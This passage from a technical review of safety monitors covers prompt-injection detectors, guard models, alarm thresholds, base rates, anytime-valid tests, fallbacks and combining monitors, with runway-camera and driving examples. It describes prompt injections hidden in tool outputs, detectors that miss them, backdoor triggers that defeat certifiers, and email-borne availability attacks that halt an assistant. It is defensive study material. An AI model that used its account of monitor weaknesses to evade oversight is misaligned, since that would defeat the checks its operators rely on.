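
Model size did not reliably predict quality in the same test. The 12-billion-parameter Llama Guard 4 scored 13 to 15 points lower in English than the 4-billion-parameter Polyglot guard.

Guard models can be fast. *COGNIT-Guard* (2026) reports an average delay of 22 milliseconds on a specialised chip, with a false-alarm rate of 0.42 per cent and a miss rate of 1.63 per cent. These are the developer's own figures. The false-alarm rate is based on one false alarm among only 238 harmless items, so the true rate could be above 2 per cent.

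When a guard checks a task can matter more than which guard is used. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) covers agents that perceive their surroundings and plan physical actions. Llama Guard raised false alarms on 2.68 per cent of safe tasks when it checked what the agent perceived, and on 18.39 per cent when it checked the agent's plans. Every guard slowed the agent down except Llama Guard on text plans, where tasks took 0.91 times as long as without a guard, possibly because the tasks it wrongly stopped ended early.

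### Detectors for hidden instructions

An assistant that reads emails or web pages can first check each document with a prompt-injection detector. Most of these detectors are small classifiers. A false alarm can stop the user's whole task.

*Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) compares fifteen detectors and two general language models prompted to act as judges. AgentDojo and τ-bench are simulated workplaces in which an agent calls tools, for example to look up a payment or an order. Liu ran their correct tool calls without an agent to get outputs known to be harmless, then planted attacks in the data, repeated the calls and labelled every output that changed as injected. BIPIA, an older test, consists of emails, tables and programming answers with attacks inserted.

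The table shows some of the results, with false alarms measured at each detector's normal threshold. For the detection rates, Liu set the threshold so that 1 per cent of the harmless items in each test raised an alarm.

| Detector | Harmless AgentDojo outputs flagged | AgentDojo tasks stopped | Caught, AgentDojo | Caught, τ-bench | Caught, BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
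| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 69.1% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 17.5% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 0.6% | 2.1% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Horizon-Labs | 0% | 0% | 82.2% | 100% | 37.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B as judge | | | 55.3% | 78.3% | 8.3% |

PIGuard flagged fewer than a third of the harmless outputs, including the message "Password updated." These alarms would have stopped three-fifths of the tasks, because a task involves several outputs and a single alarm stops it.

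A good detection rate on one test did not predict a good rate on another, probably because of the form of the training data. PIGuard did best on BIPIA, and its developers had trained it on 1,116 complete items from that test. They had also trained it on most of the attacks that Liu used in τ-bench, but as short prompts. When the τ-bench attacks appeared inside tool outputs, PIGuard caught 52.1 per cent of those it had been trained on and 55.8 per cent of the others. The Horizon-Labs detector, which was trained on structured outputs with planted instructions, did best on both workplace tests, although Liu found none of those tests' attacks in the training sources he checked.

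False-alarm rates varied less between the two workplaces. An operator can measure them with its own tools before deployment, without examples of attacks.

All of these attacks came from published collections, so Liu regards the detection rates as upper limits on how well the detectors would do against adaptive attacks. Even with fixed attacks, every detector except PIGuard missed most instructions to carry out an unrelated but harmless task, and the best of the others caught 39 per cent. *WAInjectBench* (2025) found a similar gap for web-browsing agents, where detectors caught most attacks with explicit instructions but often missed those without them.

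Raising the threshold does not always fix false alarms. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) includes harmless inputs that are easy to mistake for attacks, such as questions about security. Two detectors trained specifically on injections flagged 38 and 47 per cent of these inputs. About a third of the wrongly blocked inputs scored above 0.9, so a threshold high enough to accept them would also let many attacks through. Two general safety classifiers, Prompt Guard 2 and Llama Guard 3, flagged only 15 and 18 per cent of the harmless inputs, but they caught far fewer attacks.

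Large language models can also detect attacks. In the web-page tests of *BrowseSafe++* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest false-alarm rate of the leading models, at 3.8 to 4.8 per cent. However, models still followed some injections that they could recognise. Across fifteen models, 74 per cent of the injections that a model followed during a task were ones it flagged when asked separately to look for attacks. A separate check by the same model could therefore stop many of the attacks that succeed, but it would require another model call and raise some false alarms.

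Developers can also train the model itself to ignore hidden instructions. In OpenAI's own automated tests, GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79 per cent of injections, up from 96.23 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

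## Thresholds, false alarms and what happens after an alarm

Most monitors, including the prompt-injection detectors that Liu compared, calculate a score, and the system raises an alarm if the score crosses a threshold. Moving the threshold to reduce misses increases false alarms, so the best setting depends on how much harm each type of error causes.

### From a score to an alarm

Let p be the probability that a case is an attack or a model error, M the cost of a miss and F the cost of a false alarm. If the monitor accepts the case, the expected cost is p × M. If it flags the case, the expected cost is (1 − p) × F, because the alarm is wasted only if nothing was wrong. The monitor should therefore flag the case when

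p × M > (1 − p) × F

which is the same as

p > F / (F + M)

If a miss does 99 times as much harm as a false alarm, the monitor should flag every case with a probability of error above 1 per cent. The harm from a miss, M, includes only what an alarm would have prevented, so it is small if the fallback can do little about the error. Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, trace research on rejecting unreliable predictions back to a 1970 paper by Chow.

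Many scores are not probabilities, but developers can convert them to probabilities using labelled test cases. If 100 of 500 test cases with scores between 0.8 and 0.9 were attacks, a score in that range corresponds to an attack probability of p = 0.2.

This conversion is valid only if attacks are as common in service as in the test. Suppose half of the test cases were attacks and a score corresponded to p = 0.9, or odds of 9 to 1. If one in 10,000 cases in service is an attack, the same score corresponds to odds of 9 to 9,999, or p of about 0.0009.

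### When attacks are rare

The same arithmetic determines how many alarms are real. If b is the base rate, d the share of attacks that the monitor detects and f the share of harmless cases that it flags, then

share of alarms that are real = b × d / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

Suppose a chat assistant receives a million requests a day, and one in 10,000 is an attack. A monitor that detects 99 per cent of attacks and flags 0.1 per cent of harmless requests raises 99 real alarms and about 1,000 false ones a day, so only 9 per cent of its alarms are real.

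The table shows how this share depends on the base rate for a monitor that detects 99 per cent of attacks or errors.

| Base rate | Real alarms, 0.1% false-alarm rate | Real alarms, 1% false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5 | 99.6% | 96% |
| 1 in 100 | 91% | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9% | 1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1% | 0.1% |

The top row is close to the error rate of the runway detector that Dario and colleagues tested. False alarms are therefore a much smaller problem for a monitor that looks for that detector's errors than for one that looks for rare attacks on an assistant.

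Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied this calculation to programs that look for break-ins on computer networks. He imagined a small office whose computers produce a million log records a day, 20 of which come from intrusions. A detector that caught every intrusion would still have to flag no more than one in 100,000 harmless records for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. If it flagged one in 1,000 harmless records, only about 2 per cent of its alarms would be real.

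Axelsson concluded that the false-alarm rate limits such a detector more than the detection rate does. The same is true of the assistant's monitor. Halving its false-alarm rate would raise the share of alarms that are real from 9 to 17 per cent, while detecting all attacks instead of 99 per cent would barely change that share.

Axelsson also expected that a security officer who received mostly false alarms would soon ignore all of them, even with enough time to investigate each one. Burglars already exploit this. He says security specialists have long known that the best time to get past an electronic alarm is during the day, when staff are used to false alarms.

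An operator can also wait for further evidence before acting. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes "waiting-time policies" because acting on every alarm is expensive when attackers are rare, while ignoring alarms makes the detector useless. In the assistant example, a second independent alarm about the same user would raise the probability of an attack from 9 to 99 per cent. But alarms about one person are rarely independent. For example, a security researcher who asks harmless questions about malware may cause a false alarm every day.

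### False alarms in a video stream

A false-alarm rate that seems low for single images can be far too high for video. At 30 frames a second, a camera produces 108,000 frames an hour, so a monitor that wrongly flags 1 per cent of them raises 1,080 false alarms an hour. It would raise about 23 during a 77-second landing approach.

The monitor could wait until it has flagged three frames in a row before raising an alarm. If false alarms were independent, three in a row would occur about once every nine hours. But consecutive frames are almost identical, so glare that causes one false alarm will probably cause another in the next frame. If false alarms always came in runs of ten frames, 108 runs an hour would still trigger the three-frame rule. The rule would also delay every real alarm by two frames.

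Developers need to measure false alarms per hour or per landing on recorded video, because they cannot reliably calculate these rates from the false-alarm rate for single images.

### One AUROC, many error rates

Researchers often report only the AUROC, which does not depend on the base rate or on any particular threshold. The assistant's monitor must have an AUROC of at least 0.989, even though 91 per cent of its alarms are false.

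A monitor's error rates can also vary widely at the same AUROC. Dang and colleagues describe a monitor that used the Mahalanobis score of a network's activations. They tested it on normal CIFAR-10 photographs and on copies altered by the FGSM attack. Its AUROC was 0.848 throughout, but its error rates depended on how they set the threshold.

| Images used to set the threshold | Measure maximised | Errors caught | Correct answers rejected |
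|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | F1 | 97% | 45% |
| Normal and FGSM | F1 | 91% | 32% |
| Normal and eight other threats | F1 | 94% | 35% |
| Normal | g-mean | 91% | 32% |
| Normal and FGSM | g-mean | 88% | 29% |
| Normal and eight other threats | g-mean | 61% | 16% |

The g-mean is the square root of the product of the share of errors caught and the share of correct answers accepted. Before computing the F1 score, the researchers balanced the numbers of right and wrong predictions by repeating cases from the smaller group.

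Neither measure reflects how harmful each kind of error is. The published figures imply that the classifier was wrong on about a quarter of the test images. At that error rate, the threshold in the last row would do the least total harm of the six if a miss were as harmful as a false alarm, but the one in the first row would if a miss were ten times as harmful.

### Setting a threshold for unknown threats

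The FGSM example comes from a much larger experiment on whether a threshold still works against a threat that the monitor's developers did not expect. Dang and colleagues used three datasets of small images, two networks per dataset and four types of monitor per network, for a total of 24 monitors.

They tested each monitor against nine threats. Three were images of unfamiliar things, three were changes in image quality (brightening, blurring and pixelation), and three were adversarial attacks. The researchers set the threshold on four different sets of images:

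- normal images only
- normal images and the threat used in the test
- normal images and the other eight threats
- normal images and all nine threats.

Every test combined new normal images with new examples of one threat. The target was the classifier's errors, not unusual images.

At first, the researchers chose the threshold with the highest F1 score without balancing the data. In 116 of 864 experiments, the resulting monitor rejected every test image. They then repeated the experiments with balanced data and with the g-mean.

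The best thresholds were those set on normal images combined with the threat used in the test. This is the least realistic option, because developers who have examples of a threat can use them to train the classifier. The result suggests that many published evaluations are too optimistic, because they use thresholds set on data that closely resemble the test data.

Adding a pool of other threats to the data used to set thresholds did not solve the problem. If developers don't know which threat to expect, Dang and colleagues recommend using only normal images and maximising the g-mean. In the tests, this gave a better g-mean than the best method that included other threats, and about the same F1 score. Even when developers had examples of the threat the monitor would face, adding unrelated ones made the thresholds worse.

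The reason seems to be that threats affect scores differently. The classifier can be right about a blurred photograph with an unusual score and wrong about an adversarial image with a normal one. Mixing threats therefore spreads out the scores of both right and wrong answers. A pool of closely related threats might work better, but the researchers did not test this.

Many papers set the threshold so that the monitor accepts 95 per cent of correct answers. In these experiments, the threshold that maximised the g-mean caught more errors but also rejected more correct answers.

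### Tests that can run for years

Monitors that look for gradual changes have another problem with false alarms, because they test the same system repeatedly. If a test has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, running it on 20 independent batches of data gives a 64 per cent chance of at least one.

*Who Drifted* (2026) describes this effect in systems where one language model grades the answers of another. A standard test at the 5 per cent level, repeated after every observation, raised false alarms on 75 per cent of the unchanged streams in one dataset and 67 per cent in another. An anytime-valid test keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm below a chosen limit, however long it runs. Such a test raised false alarms on 3 per cent of the unchanged streams and detected between 83 and 100 per cent of the changes, depending on their type.

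*Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2026) explains such tests as a series of bets. Suppose an airline compares the camera's runway box with the satellite position on one image from each landing. Earlier tests showed that the two disagree at most 20 per cent of the time, whatever happened on previous landings. The monitor starts with 1 unit of imaginary money and bets on each landing that the two will disagree. Its money doubles if they disagree and falls by a quarter if they agree.

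At a disagreement rate of 20 per cent, the money is multiplied on average by

0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 1

so the monitor cannot expect to make a profit. It raises an alarm when it has 20 units. If the rate has stayed at or below 20 per cent, the chance that this ever happens is at most 1 in 20. If the chance were higher, a gambler who stopped at 20 units would have more than 1 unit on average, which is impossible with bets that are fair at best.

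To keep the probability of a false alarm at or below α, the monitor raises the alarm at 1/α units. This threshold follows from Ville's inequality, which *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) also uses to set the alarm threshold for a monitor of prediction models.

If the disagreement rate is 40 per cent from the start, the logarithm of the money grows on average by

0.4 ln 2 + 0.6 ln 0.75 = 0.105

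per landing. The monitor therefore reaches 20 units after about 29 landings. It takes longer if the change comes later, because the money shrinks while everything is normal. After 100 normal landings, the monitor would typically have only 0.0001 units left and need about 116 more to raise the alarm. Some designs restart the test to avoid this, including the monitor for credit models in *Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026).

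Kurečka and colleagues developed their monitors for robots and other systems that act according to a model of their surroundings. The monitor bets against the model's predictions of what will happen next, so an alarm means the model probably no longer fits the surroundings. The monitor cannot identify which individual outputs are wrong.

In each of 148 test cases where the model was correct, the false-alarm rate stayed below the 5 per cent limit. In 210,221 other runs, the model was wrong and a reference monitor that knew the real behaviour raised an alarm. The study's main design missed 5 per cent of these, while two older types missed 15.8 and 21.5 per cent.

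The delay before an alarm depended strongly on what information the monitor used. In one simulation, an agent moved along a line in a wind that the model did not include. A monitor with information about the wind took about 130 steps on average to raise an alarm. One that had to learn the wind's effect from the agent's position took about 350, and an older design that learned about each position separately took about 2,100.

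### When the data break the guarantee

The limit on false alarms applies only if the test's assumptions are true. One common type of anytime-valid test assumes that observations are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Frames from a landing are not exchangeable, because each one resembles the one before. Kurečka and colleagues' monitors do not need this assumption, but they need a model that predicts the next observation.

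Han and Qu (2026), in *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, tested a monitor that assumes exchangeability on five real data series, including weather, electricity and traffic. The monitor was meant to decide when to adjust a program that corrected forecasts. With a false-alarm limit of 5 per cent, about 7 of the 135 runs should have raised a false alarm, but all 135 raised alarms.

Some of these alarms may have reflected real changes in the data, so Han and Qu ran the complete system on artificial data with no drift. It raised alarms in all 60 runs. When they gave the same test exchangeable scores, it raised alarms in at most 1 run in 60. The alarms therefore came from the scores the system produced, not from a fault in the test. One possible cause is that the monitor kept changing the program whose errors it was measuring.

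The automatic adjustments triggered by these alarms did more damage than the alarms themselves. During a disturbance in the weather data, alarms kept triggering adjustments, and one forecasting model's error rose to 12 times what it was without the monitor. With two other forecasting models, the adjustments became so unstable that all six runs broke down. The runs did not break down when the correct values arrived late, as they usually would in practice, but the total error was still higher than without the monitor.

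Han and Qu recommend testing the complete system on data without drift before trusting its false-alarm limit. An operator also needs a response that does little harm when the alarm is wrong.

### How the fallback sets the price of a false alarm

The cost F in the threshold rule depends mostly on what the system does after an alarm. The table shows four possible responses by a chat assistant. The costs are invented, and a miss costs 1,000 units. For simplicity, every response prevents the same harm.

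| Response | Cost of a false alarm | Use it when p exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Pass the request to a weaker model | 1 | 0.1% |
| Refuse the request | 10 | 1% |
| Hold the reply for human review | 50 | 5% |
| Close the account | 200 | 17% |

An alarm from the monitor described earlier means a 9 per cent chance of an attack. That justifies a refusal or a review, but not closing the account. An operator can therefore set several thresholds on one score, with a mild response at a low probability and a severe one at a high probability.

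Abstaining is the simplest fallback, but it works only if the rest of the system can operate without an answer. The runway camera can skip one frame if the software still has a recent position. If the camera abstains for the whole approach, the aircraft needs another way to navigate or has to break off the landing.

Control engineers use a design called Simplex for machines that must keep moving. A complex controller normally operates the machine, and a simpler, verified controller is the backup. A switch transfers control to the backup before the machine reaches a state from which the backup could no longer recover. A false alarm therefore reduces performance somewhat, but the machine remains under control.

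This design requires the alarm to come early enough for a backup controller or a pilot to react. An aircraft flying at 70 metres per second covers the last 148 metres to the runway in about two seconds, so an alarm at that point leaves almost no time. The backup controller also needs its own source of information, because one that uses the same camera will receive the same wrong position.

### Limited human capacity

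The assistant's monitor raises about 1,100 alarms a day. If each review takes five minutes, reviewing them all takes 92 hours a day, or 12 people working eight-hour shifts. Three reviewers could check only about a quarter of the alarms. Choosing at random, they would see about 26 of the 99 real attacks that the monitor had flagged. They would do better to start with the alarms that have the highest probabilities, but each false alarm would still take time they could spend on a real one.

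Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2021), in *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors*, give two formulas for the effect of a fallback on the whole system. If a is the share of cases that go to the fallback, then

average quality = (1 − a) × model's quality + a × fallback's quality

average cost = model's cost + a × fallback's cost

The system always runs the model first, so the model's resource use counts for every case. The quality formula suits a fallback that gives a worse answer, such as a simpler model or fixed rules, while the cost formula suits one that uses more resources. Lorenz and colleagues estimate that a person takes about 1,000 times as long as a model to classify something. On that estimate, the average time is 11 times that of the model alone if 1 per cent of cases go to a person, and 101 times if 10 per cent do.

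### Attacks that provoke needless alarms

These formulas also show what an attacker can gain by causing alarms. In an availability attack, the attacker triggers the fallback so often that the system becomes slow, expensive or useless, even if the model's answers are correct.

Lorenz and colleagues studied this problem in systems that abstain when a certifier cannot prove that an answer is stable. They assumed the attacker had tampered with the model's training so that a hidden trigger in an image made the proof fail, and they measured the share of images the certifier could still certify.

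| Images | Attacker's access | Certified without attack | Certified under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Control of training | 95% | 0% |
| Digits | Added training data equal to 1% of the original | 88% | 4% or 16%, in two results |
| Traffic signs | Added training data equal to 1% of the original | 83% | 41% |

The rows differ in certified distance and training method, so they do not show which task is easier to attack. The paper's abstract attributes the 95-point drop to the attack that only added data, but in the detailed results the drop came from an attacker who controlled training.

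In the test with the 95-point drop, the model still classified 98.6 per cent of the triggered digits correctly. Tests on normal images would not have revealed the problem either, because accuracy and certification on those images were almost unchanged. Two existing methods for detecting tampered models failed to detect the tampering. A third method, which removes parts of the network, restored certification to 38 per cent at most.

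Most of these networks were small, because certifiers work poorly on larger ones. On a larger network that recognises traffic signs, the certifier could prove only 20 per cent of answers stable without the attack, and 10 per cent with it.

The damage an attacker can do by triggering alarms depends on the fallback. Lorenz and colleagues describe an app store that sends uncertified programs to human reviewers. An attacker could fill the queue and delay new apps and updates for everyone. A self-driving car that abstains at manipulated traffic signs would have to return control to its driver each time. Lorenz and colleagues conclude that a fallback must be able to handle the system's full load, because normal testing shows only how often it is needed without an attacker.

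In Liu's tests, a single alarm from a prompt-injection detector stopped an assistant's task. An attacker without access to the training data could therefore prevent the assistant from summarising an inbox by sending an email that looks like an attack. Setting aside that email and summarising the rest would limit the damage.

### What safety engineers ask of monitors and fallbacks

Engineers have to plan the response to an alarm before deploying the system. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) explains how this planning fits into a safety case, the documented argument that a system is safe enough to use. The argument applies only under specified operating conditions, so the system needs an operational-domain monitor.

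A model can fail even within its operating conditions. A traffic-sign detector built for Europe is outside its operating conditions when given an image of a Chinese sign, but it may also fail on a rare European sign that appeared in only a few training images. The monitor should detect both cases.

Hodge and colleagues say that the safety case must also include evidence that the system will stay safe throughout its time in service. Developers therefore have to specify what to do immediately after an alert, how to assess its impact and how to correct its cause. For the runway camera, the immediate action might be to hand the landing to the pilot. Engineers would then check whether the same fault could affect other aircraft, and might restrict use of the camera until they had corrected the fault.

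Established standards were not designed around learned models. In *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, a white paper by specialists from companies including Airbus, Renault and Thales, Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021) discuss DO-178C for aircraft software and ISO 26262 for road vehicles. They point out that, unlike conventional software, a learned component gets its behaviour largely from data rather than from instructions. They list resilience among seven main challenges for certifying learned components. Hodge and colleagues (2025) still quoted the view that existing safety standards do not adequately address the specific problems of autonomous systems.

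## Combining monitors: coverage, order and cost

One monitor rarely covers every kind of failure, so engineers often run several and need a rule to combine their outputs into one decision. The system raises an alarm under the "any" rule if at least one monitor flags the case, and under the "all" rule only if every monitor does. Doctors face the same choice when they give a patient two tests for one disease, and much of the mathematics comes from medicine.

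### Any monitor or all monitors

Suppose monitor 1 flags a share d₁ of attacks and a share f₁ of harmless cases, and monitor 2 flags shares d₂ and f₂. The formulas in the table assume that the two monitors' verdicts are independent, both among attacks and among harmless cases. *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making* (Böttcher, D’Orsogna and Chou, 2025) derives these formulas for medical tests.

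| Rule | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Any | 1 − (1 − d₁)(1 − d₂) | 1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂) |
| All | d₁ × d₂ | f₁ × f₂ |

The chat assistant in the base-rate example receives 100 attacks among a million requests a day. One monitor detects 90 per cent of attacks and flags 1 per cent of harmless requests, and the other detects 80 per cent and flags 2 per cent. The any rule catches 98 attacks and raises about 29,800 false alarms, while the all rule catches only 72 attacks but raises about 200 false alarms. Under the any rule 0.3 per cent of alarms are real, compared with 26 per cent under the all rule.

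Böttcher and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about testing for disease. When a disease is rare, most mistakes are false positives, and requiring two positive results removes many of them. Missed cases matter more when the disease is common, and the any rule, which requires only one positive result, does better.

With three monitors, the system can also follow the majority. If each monitor detects 90 per cent of attacks and flags 5 per cent of harmless cases, a majority of three detects 97 per cent and flags 0.7 per cent. There are 256 ways to turn three yes-or-no verdicts into one decision, and Böttcher and colleagues wrote a program that searches for the best rules. For three coronavirus tests that each detected 68 to 75 per cent of infections, one of the best rules gave a positive result if the third test was positive or both of the others were. It detected 84.6 per cent of infections,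 with a calculated false-positive rate of 0.003 per cent. These combined rates also assume independence.

### Monitors that make the same mistakes

Let ρ be the correlation between the two verdicts on attacks. The probability that both monitors flag an attack is then

d₁d₂ + ρ√(d₁(1 − d₁)d₂(1 − d₂))

This generalizes the formula for two redundant models. The second term raises the detection rate of the "all" rule and lowers that of the "any" rule by the same amount. The same holds for false alarms, with f in place of d and the correlation on harmless cases in place of ρ.

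Even a weak correlation between monitors can greatly increase the number of false alarms under the all rule when false alarms are rare. In the assistant example, a correlation of 0.1 on harmless requests raises the number of false alarms from 200 to about 1,600 a day.

Under the any rule, a second monitor helps only with attacks that the first one missed. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* explains that a second test detects fewer of the cases that the first test missed when the two tests are positively dependent.

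In *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests performed in sequence*, Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues (2024) calculated the effect for a bowel cancer stool test. A single test detected 90 per cent of cancers and wrongly flagged 9.9 per cent of people without cancer. The table shows the expected outcome of testing everyone twice and acting on any positive result.

| Correlation between the two results | Cancers detected | People without cancer flagged |
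|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.0% | 18.9% |
| 0.25 | 96.8% | 16.6% |
| 0.50 | 94.5% | 14.4% |
| 0.75 | 92.2% | 12.2% |

The same 1,309 patients also had real results from a second test, which found no cancer that the first had missed and flagged another 48 people without cancer. The data included only ten cancers, so the second test's true benefit could be larger, but the result is a warning against adding a monitor that closely resembles the first.

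Different products can also make the same mistakes. Böttcher and colleagues compared nine antibody tests in pairs and found that, on average, both tests detected an infection 42 per cent more often than they would if their results were independent. For two tests that each detect 60 per cent of infections, this would reduce the detection rate of the any rule from 84 to 69 per cent.

An operator who does not know the correlation can still calculate limits on the combined detection rate. Under the any rule, it is at least the better monitor's rate and at most the sum of the two rates. Under the all rule, it is at most the weaker monitor's rate and at least the sum of the two rates minus 1. In the assistant example, the any rule catches between 90 and 100 per cent of attacks, and the all rule between 70 and 80 per cent.

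*From Correlation to Cause* (2026) combined a monitor that reads features in a language model's activations with a hand-written sentence parser. Under the all rule, the pair detected every target case and raised no false alarms. A pair under this rule cannot detect more cases than its weaker member, so the parser must also have detected every case, and it raised no false alarms by itself. The parser alone would therefore have done as well as the pair in this test, although the paper calls the pair strictly better than either monitor alone.

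### A cheap monitor before a costly one

If the first monitor in a cascade costs c₁ per case, the second costs c₂ for each case it reads, and e is the share of cases escalated, the average cost is

cost = c₁ + e × c₂

*StepShield* (2026) uses this formula for AI agents, with a first stage of fixed rules so cheap that it sets c₁ to zero. The escalated share is

e = b × d₁ + (1 − b) × f₁

where b is the base rate. When attacks are rare, e is almost equal to f₁, so harmless traffic determines nearly all of the cost.

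If the second monitor must confirm every alarm, the cascade follows the all rule. Its detection rate is d₁ multiplied by the share of escalated attacks that the second monitor flags. That share cannot exceed 1, so the cascade cannot detect more attacks than its first stage does. Google's windowed probe, used as the first stage, would limit the detection of new jailbreaks to 57.5 per cent at its tested threshold, however good the second monitor was. Developers can lower the first stage's threshold, which raises both d₁ and e.

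Running the monitors in series saves far fewer runs under the any rule when attacks are rare, because the second monitor must check every input that the first accepts. In both cases, the verdicts are the same as when the monitors run in parallel, but there are fewer runs and a longer wait for inputs that need both monitors.

In a third arrangement, the first monitor accepts or flags clear cases itself and passes only the uncertain ones to the next monitor. The attacks it accepts limit the overall detection rate, and the harmless cases it flags set a minimum for the false-alarm rate.

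Kramár and colleagues trace the idea back to a 2001 system by Viola and Jones for finding objects in images, in which a first layer that needed little computation discarded most of the parts that contained nothing of interest. Anthropic's cascade, described earlier, applies the same idea to conversations. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) combined a probe with language models of several sizes. The combination did better than either part alone with every model except the largest, Llama 3.3 70B. When the language model was better than the probe, the combination could typically match it with a half to a third of the computation.

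*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) gives a full account of costs for a cascade that looks for break-ins on computer networks. On a two-day test run, the daily traffic fell at each stage:

| Stage | Cases per day | Time added per case | Cost per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple detectors | 422,509 events | 11 microseconds | $0.0001 |
| Language model | 85 alerts | 0.9 or 6.1 seconds | $0.07 or $0.76 |
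| Human analysts | 42 to 47 alerts, 2 or 3 of them false | | |

The two language model values are for a small and a large version of Gemini. Between the first two stages, the system merged 4,732 detector signals into alerts. It also let 21 rare and severe signals bypass the language model. At the stated price per call, having the model read every event would cost roughly $340 or $3,800 a day.

A system that combines signals also depends on when they arrive. In another test, the researchers delayed some records and dropped 2 per cent of them. One method of combining signals then detected 57.9 per cent of attacks, down from 62.3 per cent, and its median delay rose from 2.7 to 5.3 seconds.

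### Three monitors on the runway camera

Dario and colleagues measured how well monitors work together on the runway camera. They trained a small detector, YOLOv5-n, on 6,410 computer-generated images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 images of 79 other runways. The detector was wrong on 20.2 per cent of the test images.

The first of their three monitors is the operational-domain check on the aircraft's position and attitude, and the second is the out-of-distribution check on brightness and other image properties. The third, an out-of-model-scope monitor, reads the numbers in the last layer before the output. Developers group these numbers for correct training detections and store the range of each group as a "box". The monitor flags a detection whose numbers fall outside all the boxes. These monitors differ from the three kinds compared in earlier sections because none of them looks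 for contradictions, tests nearby inputs or searches for attacks.

The system rejects an image if any monitor flags it. The last two columns show the results that independent monitors would have given.

| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Gain if independent | Cost if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.202 | 0 | | |
| Operational domain | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | | |
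| Out of distribution | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | | |
| Out of model scope | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | | |
| First and second | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.275 | 0.078 | 0.279 |
| First and third | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.203 | 0.077 | 0.212 |
| Second and third | 0.071 | 0.131 | 0.202 | 0.073 | 0.204 |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 0.102 | 0.322 |

To get the figure of 0.102, divide each monitor's safety gain by 0.202. The monitors catch 22.8, 20.3 and 19.8 per cent of the errors. If they were independent, all three would miss

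0.772 × 0.797 × 0.802 = 0.494

of the errors and catch the other 0.506, and 0.506 × 0.202 is 0.102. The same calculation for the correct images gives an availability cost of 0.322. The measured values are slightly lower, so the monitors overlap a little more than independent ones would.

Dario and colleagues take this as evidence that the monitors complement each other. However, independence does not make a monitor useful, because random alarms are independent too. Together, the three monitors catch 48 per cent of the errors and reject 39 per cent of the images the detector got right. Rejecting the same number of images at random would have caught 41 per cent of the errors. The detector is still wrong on 18 per cent of the images that the monitors accept.

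The third monitor does the most to separate errors from correct images, flagging 20 per cent of errors and 8 per cent of correct images. The first flags 23 per cent of errors and 20 per cent of correct images, and the second flags 20 and 19 per cent. These figures somewhat undervalue the first monitor, since its purpose is to keep the system within its specified conditions, even where the detector is right. Inside the approach cone, the other two monitors catch 33 per cent of the remaining errors and reject 24 per cent of the correct images.

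The order of the monitors affects how much computing the system does, but not which images it rejects. The first two monitors reject 35 per cent of the test images, so the detector does not have to run on those.

In a second experiment, the researchers degraded the images in five ways at three levels of severity and tested the last two monitors. These are some of the results, as shares of the detector's errors and of its correct answers:

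| Degradation | Detector wrong | Out of distribution: errors caught | Correct images rejected | Out of model scope: errors caught | Correct images rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild fog | 24% | 37% | 41% | 21% | 10% |
| Medium frosted blur | 39% | 16% | 22% | 16% | 18% |
| Strong brightness | 61% | 100% | 100% | 34% | 25% |
| Mild noise | 32% | 100% | 99.7% | 12% | 17% |
| Strong noise | 82% | 100% | 100% | 6% | 46% |

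The out-of-distribution monitor has the highest safety gain in the study, 0.816 under strong noise, but it achieves this by rejecting every image. It rejects at least 98 per cent of the images in seven of the 15 degraded sets. It detects the degradation but cannot identify which images the detector will get wrong. Under mild noise, it therefore rejects nearly all of the 68 per cent of images that the detector still handles correctly. The researchers consider this acceptable because such images are rare in practice.

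Under noise, the out-of-model-scope monitor flags correct answers more often than wrong ones. This is probably because it checks the boxes the detector draws, so it has nothing to check when the detector misses the runway entirely.

Dario and colleagues conclude that the combination raises too many false alarms for safety-critical use as it stands. They chose simple monitors to illustrate their scheme, so better ones might achieve more. False alarms were also a problem for Kaakai and Raffi's brightness and blur checks, making up 21 to 32 per cent of all alarms.

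### A safer driver and a less useful monitor

A monitor's detection rate depends on which errors the model makes. In *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) tested how further training of the model affects a fixed monitor.

The study used a driving simulator in which a neural network steered a car through a city. The monitor used lidar and ordinary software to measure the distance and speed of objects ahead, and braked if a crash was near. The researchers saved the network at five stages of training and ran each version through 2,400 scenarios without the monitor. They then replayed every recorded trip and let the monitor brake during the last two seconds before a crash.

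The table compares the second and fifth versions, which were the two safest without the monitor.

| Traffic | Version | Crashes per km without monitor | Crashes prevented | Crashes per km with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 2 | 0.50 | 76% | 0.120 |
| Normal | 5 | 0.29 | 57% | 0.125 |
| Twice the pedestrians | 2 | 0.48 | 73% | 0.130 |
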